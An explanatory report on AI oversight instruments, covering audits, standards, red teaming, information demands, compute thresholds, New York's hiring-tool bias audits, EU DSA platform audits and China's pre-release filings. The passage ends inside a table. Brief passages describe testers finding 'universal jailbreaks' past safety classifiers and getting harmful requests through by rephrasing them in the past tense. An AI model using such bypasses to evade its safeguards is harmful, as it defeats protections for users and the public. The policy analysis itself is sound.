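# Mandatory audits, standards, red teaming and information demands in AI regulation

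## What regulators need to know and the four ways they ask

Audits, technical standards, red teaming and information demands are the main legal instruments governments use to find out how companies build, test and use artificial intelligence. All four were used in other fields before AI. Accountants audit company books, engineers write standards for plugs and bridges, security firms break into their clients' networks on request, and regulators demand documents. But an inspector learns fairly little from reading the code of a modern AI model, because the model gets its behaviour from training on enormous amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most of what an inspector would want is in the training data, the test results and the developer's internal records.

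### The information gap

A model's developer (the "provider" in EU law) knows what data it used, which safety problems it found and how the model did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research on AI risks, notes that much of this stays inside the company. The authority sees the product, as any customer does, and whatever the company chooses to publish. Until recently, it might not even have known that a model existed. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), governments learnt of new leading systems from the public announcement or because a company volunteered the news. Outsiders can't build a copy to examine either, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

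The gap is widest for models that a company runs only for its own staff. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that may be able to change the company's code or launch new training runs. Outsiders can learn about a product on the market without the company's help, because users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. They get no such signals from an internal system. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US federal inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where the manufacturer must file its trial protocols before testing starts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges the problem in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which states that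 today "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

Even developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and they often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. A regulator with every document in the company's files would therefore still have open questions, which is one reason to require tests as well as documents.

### The four instruments

In an audit, an independent party checks a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. New York City, for example, requires a bias audit of software that helps employers make hiring decisions (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*). The *International AI Safety Report* also counts a company's reviews of itself as audits, but these lack the independence that makes an audit useful to a regulator.

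A technical standard is a written specification, from a recognised body, of how to build, manage or test something. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A standard specifies what a company has to write down and gives an auditor criteria to check against. Without one, the company decides in its own policy what "safe" means. Regulators can't obtain information from a company through a standard alone.

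In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have let government testers from the United Kingdom and the United States work on non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen for harmful content. The testers found several ways past the filters, including "universal jailbreaks", tricks that work across many kinds of forbidden request. The companies used the results to strengthen the filters (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*).

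An information demand is an authority's request for documents, answers or access, with a legal penalty for not complying. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy ask a developer for its code, training data and model weights, the numbers produced by training that are in effect the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between audits, evaluations and red teaming, which people often treat as one activity. Suppose a company promises that its chatbot will not help with cyberattacks. In an evaluation, testers send the chatbot a thousand harmful requests and report what share it refused. A red team has no fixed list and spends a week looking for a phrasing that gets through, sometimes just by putting the request in the past tense. An audit may use both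 methods to determine whether the company's promise holds. The auditors check whether the tests took place as described, whether the safeguard that passed them is the one now running, and whether the results meet the criterion set by the law or the company. A red team's failure to find a problem settles none of this. It does not even show that the risk is low, because testers with little time or access miss a lot.

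A disclosure duty is a standing obligation to publish or file certain information without being asked, whereas an official makes an information demand when a question arises in a particular case. California, for example, requires large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper's comparison of the laws suggests that each is weak where the other is strong. The Californian filing arrives on schedule from every company the rule covers, but it is only a summary. An official can demand details as specific as the training data, but only if they already know which company to ask and what to ask for, and they have no reason to ask about a secret internal model.

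### What any rule has to settle

Whichever instrument a legislature picks, it has to specify whom the law covers, what they must provide and when, who may see that material, how it will be checked, what a company may redact, and what happens if it refuses or lies. Laws that look similar at first differ a great deal on these points.

Coverage is the hardest to write. Many AI laws use a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For standard designs, a rule of thumb puts this at six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

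training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations. Several US laws set their threshold for "frontier" models, the most capable general ones, at that figure. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and adds further duties. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that laws use this measure because larger training runs have produced more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage. The measure is also practical because a company can estimate it before training starts, whereas it can't test what a model can do until the model exists.

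A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross it, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. Meanwhile, better training methods let strong models stay below it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded that a 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 instead, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to burden Anthropic more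 than most of its rivals, which makes the proposal easier to trust. But no single threshold solves both problems, because a lower one would also cover more models of no special concern.

Models also use computing power after training, and a model performs better when it gets more time to work on each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold rules and finds none that imposes a duty based on this later use. It concludes that compute works as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look, which seems about right.

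Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and the rules rely on the company's own figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical check in any of the jurisdictions it examined. Kwon and Casper describe the circular problem that results. The regulator needs facts such as training compute to show that a company falls under the law, but it cannot compel the company to hand them over until it has shown that. New York has partly solved this by requiring developers to register themselves.

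A law's coverage can also depend on revenue, which spares small firms and is easy to check, but revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do. Coverage can instead depend on the type of use, regardless of the model's size, as with New York City's rules for hiring tools. Brundage and colleagues prefer to use capability, and count any system no more than a year behind the best as frontier. This comes closest to the actual risk, but someone has to test the system before anyone knows whether the rule applies.

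A company may have to provide anything from a one-page summary to the model itself, and when it must do so matters nearly as much as what it provides. Product law usually requires the check at the point of sale, but an internal model may never be sold. Kwon and Casper imagine one that passes an assessment in January, then is retrained daily and given new tools throughout February. By March it may be a substantially different system, but if the company decides which changes are "material" and calls each one minor, it does not have to file a new report. Charnock and colleagues suggest new test scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

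Under most proposals, the regulator or auditor gets the full text and the public gets a summary or a copy from which the company has redacted confidential passages. Charnock and colleagues add that some facts quickly become less sensitive, so a company could give them to the regulator at once and publish them after a short delay. Someone outside the company needs to read the redacted passages, because otherwise redaction becomes another way to withhold information.

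The laws are weakest on verification. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, but Kwon and Casper (January 2026) found that neither California's law nor New York's gave the state any mechanism to test whether a company's summaries match what happens inside it. The penalties also have gaps. The federal bill would forbid a developer that does not cooperate to deploy its model, but it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not affect a company that keeps its model in-house.

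### How far in a tester can look

A tester with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the tester inspect the model's weights and the intermediate values it computes, and train it further to see what changes. Grey-box access is anything in between. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data, source code and the company's own test results.

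Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a toxin. A tester who sees only its outputs may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, has learnt to refuse, or produced an answer that a separate filter blocked. With white-box access, the tester can study the model without the filter and train it a little further to see whether the knowledge emerges. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a small number of new training examples restored abilities that developers had tried to remove. At least one experiment has since measured how much extra access improves an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum for any audit, because outputs provide evidence about the actual system rather than the company's description of it.

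Developers have sound reasons to limit access. Weights can be copied like any other file, and anyone who copies them gets the product without paying for the training and can remove its safeguards. Even without theft, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. A detailed account of the safeguards would also help people who want to get around them. If security were the only concern, the best policy before release would be to give no one access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists security as the main benefit of that policy.

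Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the risk of leaks. Auditors can run white-box tests through interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, work in secure rooms on company premises, and sign confidentiality contracts like those financial auditors already sign. A clever auditor might still be able to reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal values obtained through the interfaces. But Casper and colleagues also observe that AI companies constantly recruit one another's researchers, so a developer's own staff may be more likely to leak information than its auditors.

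### The case for outside checks, and against

The argument for bringing in outsiders is mostly about incentives. The company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also loses ground to competitors while it waits, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. They also report that government testers in Britain and the United States have found problems before release that developers then fixed. Those tests were voluntary, so they show that outsiders can find problems but not that a law is needed to give them access. The access companies gave when no law required it is better evidence on that question. As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone much beyond black-box testing.

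Cost is the most common objection. Audits take staff time and computing power and may delay a release, and they cost more at higher levels of assurance, meaning how much confidence the auditor's conclusion justifies. Brundage and colleagues accept this and add that under a voluntary scheme only the careful companies pay. That is a stronger objection to voluntary audits than to audits in general, since a compulsory audit, such as Illinois now requires of frontier developers, at least spreads the burden. The second worry is leaks, and no safeguard removes that risk entirely.

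The objection that audits produce paperwork without safety is harder to answer. An auditor can complete a checklist that covers the wrong things, and Casper and colleagues warn that a poor audit can be worse than none because it gives the public and the regulator false confidence. Better access helps only if the auditor wants to use it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they examine, and to work under standard terms of engagement so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.

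## Two audit laws already in operation: New York hiring tools and large EU platforms

Two audit laws have been in force long enough to show whether these worries come true. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, which published their first reports in November 2024. Legislators wrote neither law for frontier models, but both make a company pay an outsider to check an automated system and then publish the result. Researchers have since examined much of the published material.

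### What New York City requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. These tools use machine learning, statistics or AI to turn a person's application into a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation to interview. The law covers software whose output helps decide who advances for a job or promotion in the city, but not spam filters or spreadsheets.

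The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its final rules. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. For example, a firm needs an audit if it bases 50% of its decision on the software's score, 30% on a test and 20% on references. Another firm using the same software would not need one if it weighted the score and the test at 40% each, because the score would not outweigh the test.

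The auditor cannot have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. Employers that use the same tool may pool their records. If there is too little real data for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data instead, but the published summary must include the reason and the data's source.

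Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the number of applicants and the results for each group. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the rules don't require the employer to provide one. The employer files nothing with the city, and the city keeps no public collection of the audits.

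The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

All these duties fall on the employer, although most employers lease their tools from vendors that train and maintain the models. The city can regulate employers within its borders but has no such power over software companies based elsewhere. According to *Null Compliance*, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the tool's training data and inner workings. The law therefore requires employers to provide information they often have little of. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law also doesn't specify how the auditor should get access to the tool, what evidence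 to collect or how to interpret it.

### The impact ratio

The rules do specify one calculation exactly:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 80 women apply for a job, and the software passes 40 men and 24 women. The selection rates are 40/100 = 0.40 and 24/80 = 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants, then divides those shares in the same way.

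US federal agencies use a "four-fifths rule", under which a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool without violating that law.

The ratio compares outcomes between groups and doesn't measure whether the software picks good employees. A tool that selected applicants at random would score close to 1.00. Nobody can tell from a ratio of 0.75 why women were selected less often, or whether human recruiters would have treated them better, since the law doesn't require audits of recruiters. The required audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject every applicant over fifty and still score 1.00 for every group the audit covers.

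Audits of scoring tools compare the shares of men and women who score above the median, but employers often use a different cutoff to make decisions. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. If the employer then interviews only the twenty highest scorers, and sixteen of them are men, the interview rate is 0.04 for women and 0.16 for men, a ratio of 0.25 that the audit would not detect.

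A single selection can also change a small group's impact ratio substantially. In a sample audit that the city included in its rules, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sensible, but *Null Compliance* found that the omitted figures were mostly for Indigenous groups.

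Missing data can shift the result even more. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 bias audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and 83% of them lacked the race or sex of some applicants. They calculated the highest and lowest ratios that the missing data could produce. In the example above, suppose another 40 applicants had not stated their sex. If all were women and the tool had rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 24/120 = 0.20 and their ratio 0.50. If the tool had selected them all, the women's rate would be 64/120 = 0.53, and the men would have the lower rate, with a ratio of 0.75.

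On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.80. When Gerchick and colleagues made the fairer assumption that the missing applicants had a similar mix of groups to the known ones, the figure was 28%. That is still high enough that a reader can't take a good published ratio at face value.

### What employers published, and what their silence means

In October and November 2023, *Null Compliance* tested whether job seekers could find the required documents. Researchers trained 155 Cornell University students, who searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to half an hour each. The employers were a random sample from a list made up largely of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask about documents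 the students had missed. The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, and 11 employers had published both.

About 95% of the employers posted nothing, but the study explains why nobody can know whether they broke the law. An employer that posted nothing may not use an automated hiring tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law's definition doesn't cover the one it uses. It may be waiting for an auditor, may never have heard of the law, or may have had an audit done and not published the result. Some of these explanations are lawful and some are not, and outsiders can't tell which one applies. The study calls this situation "null compliance".

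Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't check these replies, because whether the law applies can depend on how much weight an employer gives a tool's score in its hiring decisions. Regulators of frontier models have the same trouble verifying training compute, but a developer can't easily undo a large training run, while an employer can leave the hiring law's scope by changing that weight.

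Employers with bad results have a strong reason not to publish them. A published ratio below 0.80 could help a federal investigator or an applicant's lawyer build a discrimination case, which may cost the employer far more than the city's fines. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the study's reports were below 0.80. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study recalled that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This is what one would expect to see if employers withheld bad results, though it doesn't prove that they did.

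Gerchick and colleagues examined a larger, later collection of audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.80. This conflicts less with the earlier figure than it seems to, because a single audit can contain many ratios. The city's sample audit of a selection tool has 23, so many audits can include a low ratio even if low ratios are rare.

They also found plenty of poor work. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio exceeded 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because no group can be selected at a higher rate than the most selected group. Some audits used randomly generated test data, so their results showed little about how the tool treats people. When employers had pooled their records, readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the report. The researchers could find 2024 successors for 13 of 25 reports from 2023,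 and some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review that called the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

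The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how employers had posted the results. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. It had taken the 32 names from lists of employers with published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so its review left out every employer that had not published an audit.

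The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints, and doesn't receive most of them, will see little evidence of non-compliance whatever employers do. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It would not research why it got so few complaints or set up a process to look for violations without waiting for them.

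The sources disagree about whether the department could have done more. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that the department may enforce the law proactively but rarely does. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their figures agree with DLA Piper's.

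WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department under Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission and has more money and staff than the department had before. But the department polices many kinds of business, so hiring software will get only part of its attention.

### The EU's audits of large platforms

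The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a much broader audit. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each of them must hire an independent auditor at least once a year, at its own expense, to judge whether it complies with the act. The auditor must examine how the service moderates content, protects minors, records its advertising and gives researchers access to data. Under the act's central provisions, a company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service, such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights (Article 34), and reduce them (Article 35). Both duties extend to the algorithms that decide what users see.

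Auditors must reach their conclusions with "reasonable assurance". The term comes from financial auditing, where it means high but not absolute confidence, based on enough evidence to state that a company complies. Under the weaker "limited assurance", an auditor checks less and states only that they found no sign of noncompliance. A financial auditor can check a company's figures against detailed accounting rules, but the DSA has no comparable rules for how much a platform must reduce a risk to elections, so it isn't obvious what an auditor is supposed to be confident about.

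The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each duty. If an opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend changes, and the platform then has a month to produce an "audit implementation report" setting out how it will make them, or why it won't and what it will do instead. The Commission receives the full report, and the public gets a version without the confidential passages, such as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025). The Commission can fine a company that breaks the act up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which for the largest platforms amounts to billions of euros.

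### What the platform audits found

Nineteen services published audits in the first round, in November 2024. Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them. *From regulation to reality*, written by KPMG staff and published in Compact, counts unfavourable overall opinions for 18 of the 19. But an auditor can fault a platform on one duty and pass it on others, and the results were much better on the most important duties, those in Articles 34 and 35. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all nineteen reports and found that most conclusions on these articles were "positive" or "positive with comments". Only X, formerly Twitter, received negative ones.

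Albert attributes this to what the auditors chose to check. They mostly confirmed that a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, had linked each risk to a countermeasure, and had paperwork that met the act's formal requirements. The act requires a platform to reassess its risks before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. At least three auditors, including those of Google Search and Booking.com, recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do this. They did not say whether any particular feature should have triggered a new assessment, because they would first have had to decide what "critical" means. As a result, the platforms largely set the standard they were audited against.

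X's auditor, FTI Consulting, was bolder and concluded that X had not properly examined how its recommendation algorithms, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a safeguard, while FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving the posts up created a risk.

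X declined to follow the recommendations, arguing that the Commission was already investigating it on the same duties and might reach a different view from FTI's. For the second round it replaced FTI, whose opinion had been critical, with BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The act allows a change of auditor, and EU rules for some other kinds of audit require one periodically, so the switch alone doesn't prove that X was seeking a more lenient one.

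BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors in many cases to withhold an opinion where the Commission has opened an investigation, because the Commission may hold evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. In the first round of audits, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received such "disclaimers" on Articles 34 and 35. The group's reason is somewhat convincing, but Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. As a result, the public doesn't get the auditor's opinion on the platforms that the Commission has chosen to investigate. The legal basis for the disclaimers is disputed, and as of December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed it.

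The second round, in November 2025, covered 23 services. In its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), KPMG found that content moderation drew more negative opinions than any other duty. Of the original 19 services, only X and AliExpress had changed auditor.

Zornetta (2026) found significant problems even in how the first nineteen audits verified the platforms' compliance with transparency duties, which are far more concrete than the duty to reduce systemic risk. Albert adds that the reports describe methods and evidence so vaguely that readers can seldom tell how an auditor reached an opinion. An outsider can recalculate a New York impact ratio from the published counts, but has no comparable way to check a "positive" opinion on systemic risk.

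### ChatGPT comes under the regime

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Its developer, OpenAI, has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Platforms start to publish their audits in the second year after the duties begin to apply (IEU Monitoring, *Q&A on audit reports under Digital Services Act*). An audit of ChatGPT will therefore probably not be public before 2028.

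It isn't yet clear how much of ChatGPT the auditor will examine. The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these are only some of its users, and that many conversations never involve a web search. But Article 34 also covers risks from "related systems", and they see a case for treating the chat function as one. They argue that even on a narrower reading, OpenAI would have to look at how the design of the underlying model, including its training data, affects the information people receive.

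The act already covered AI-generated search results, because Google Search was on the list. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using the act's data access provisions to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, take readers away from news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the designation to let researchers investigate ChatGPT in the same way. In both cases, the audit concerns a service that people in the EU use. A model that OpenAI keeps for its own staff has no such users, so the Commission would have to ask about it under the AI Act, which lets it demand information from the makers of general-purpose models.

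### One statistic or a whole system

Anyone who has the counts can recompute an impact ratio, which is how Gerchick and colleagues could spot impossible values and selection rates that didn't match the numbers beside them. Because every employer uses the same calculation, their results can also be compared, at least in principle. But the audit ignores whatever the formula leaves out, so an employer can comply in full without learning whether its software is any good.

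An auditor who has to judge a whole compliance system can pursue any problem they find. FTI could not have used a formula to discover that a policy that X described as a safeguard might also create a risk. But this kind of audit depends much more on the auditor's skill and willingness to offend a client, and in most of the first-round reports, the auditors checked only whether a process existed. A wide scope also helps little if the auditor may withhold an opinion on the most contested duties.

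A legislature could combine the two by requiring a few figures that outsiders can check and asking the auditor to judge what the figures miss. The researchers' proposals go some way in this direction. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit their audits in a standard format to a public collection that keeps the old versions. *Null Compliance* would have the law cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give the result, which would make a missing audit much easier to interpret. For the EU, Albert wants the Commission to spell out what it expects from audits of Articles 34 and 35.

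Defenders of both laws reply that the paperwork itself has effects. *Null Compliance* criticizes Local Law 144 but argues that it makes employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, which is some evidence for this. The law has also created a market for auditors, and a stricter law could draw on their experience. None of this shows that hiring has become fairer. An employer that drops the software goes back to human recruiters, whose bias nobody has measured.

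The European Commission gives outside auditors a special role in assessing compliance before its own slower investigations reach a result. KPMG staff writing in Compact see "a wealth of work" by platforms to comply. They also count 18 unfavourable opinions out of 19, which is evidence against the idea that auditors approve whatever a client shows them. KPMG earns fees from these audits, so its praise should be treated with some caution, but critics partly agree. Albert accepts that the reports give outsiders a baseline view of how platforms comply. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists some useful disclosures, including the benchmarks platforms had set for themselves.

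The defence is strongest where outsiders can use the published documents. Researchers exposed the faults in both regimes by reading the audits, and the New York Comptroller started from the researchers' lists. Such outside scrutiny depends on companies having to publish and on a regulator acting on what others find. New York's department declined to commit to a full investigation of the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, but it had not yet decided whether X had broken the systemic-risk duties on which FTI had faulted it a year earlier.

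## China's tests and filings before a public release

China requires a check before a generative AI service reaches the public, whereas the New York and EU laws require checks on systems already in use. Chinese officials also do part of the testing. The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which is available in English in the legal archive AGORA. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the measures with six other departments in July 2023, and they took effect that August.

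### Who has to file

The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Only services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" need a security assessment and a filing. These are, roughly, services that could influence what many people think or get them to act together. An earlier draft would have required every provider to apply for an assessment, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

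The narrower wording exempts fewer products than it seems to. The duty generally applies to any chatbot or image generator open to the public, and perhaps to some products meant only for businesses, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. The article draws on interviews from spring 2024 with Chinese lawyers who guide companies through the process.

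Training compute does not affect whether a developer must file. Even a small public chatbot needs a filing, but the Measures exempt anyone who develops or uses the technology without offering it to the public. A developer can therefore keep the most capable model in the country in-house without filing, so the internal models that worry Kwon and Casper are outside the Chinese rules too.

An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed registers with the local CAC office through a separate process. It must then show users the model's name and filing number. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

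### Two registers with similar names

China already had a register of algorithms when the Measures appeared. Since March 2022 companies have had to file certain algorithms that recommend, rank or filter content, and since January 2023 those that synthesise speech, images or video as well (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). The 2022 rules give a company ten working days after launch to file its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a summary for publication. Because the filing is due after launch, it can't be used to stop a product from launching.

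The Measures refer to this older procedure, but according to Bit Wise, the CAC has in practice added a second, much stricter one for generative services. Lawyers call the result a "dual registration system". The algorithm registration usually comes first and is largely a formality.

For the second filing, the company assesses its own service or hires someone to do it. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for the legal part of the assessment must sign the report. The company submits the report with its user agreement, its rules for the workers who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives the provincial authorities accounts to try the model before release.

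Officials then test the model, or possibly have outside agencies do so. If they aren't satisfied, the company retrains it and tries again. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or only pass the documents to the national CAC, and practice may differ by province. Once the national CAC accepts the filing, the service goes on a public list.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this process closer to licensing than to the mere registration some lawyers have described, because regulators withhold their acceptance until the model satisfies them. Bit Wise's interviews support his view. One lawyer said that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust the model and resubmit, but a company that keeps resubmitting has no product on the market. Euronews (2024) reported that one developer had told the Financial Times that its model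 had not passed the first round and that the reasons were unclear. The wait may have shortened since. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time in the city to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

Officials can still inspect and penalize a service after its release. During an inspection, the provider must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work, and give the inspectors technical help. If other laws set no penalty for a violation, officials can issue a warning or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make them or the case is serious. Major app stores also began to check AI apps for compliance before listing them, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*.

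### The test standard

The Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect other people's rights, but they don't say how to measure any of this. TC260, a national committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied the method in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's English translation is titled *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Some of the companies that take the test helped write it. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei helped draft both documents, and DeepSeek joined them for the second.

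Geopolitechs' *What's in China's New National Standard* explains that the "T" in GB/T 45654 marks it as a recommended standard, while a plain "GB" marks a mandatory one. But the standard's introduction states that it supports the filing process, so a company that ignores it will have to persuade officials in some other way. TC260-003 allowed a company to depart from a requirement if it proved that its own measures were equally safe, an option that EU law also gives companies that don't follow its technical standards.

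Both texts list the same 31 risks in five groups. The first group has eight risks and covers violations of core socialist values, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, and spreading pornography or false information. Nine risks concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights, including privacy and health. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

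Testing begins with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the company samples the content and must not collect it if more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers the first 29 risks. It samples again after collection and applies the same limit. After the company filters the data, people check at least 4,000 random items, of which 96% must be clean, and software checks at least 10% of the data, of which 98% must be clean.

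The company then writes questions to test the model. Its main question bank must have at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each other risk. Of two smaller banks, one contains questions the model should refuse and the other contains questions it should answer. The company should update the main bank and the refusal bank at least once a month.

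| Check | Minimum size of bank | Minimum random sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% |
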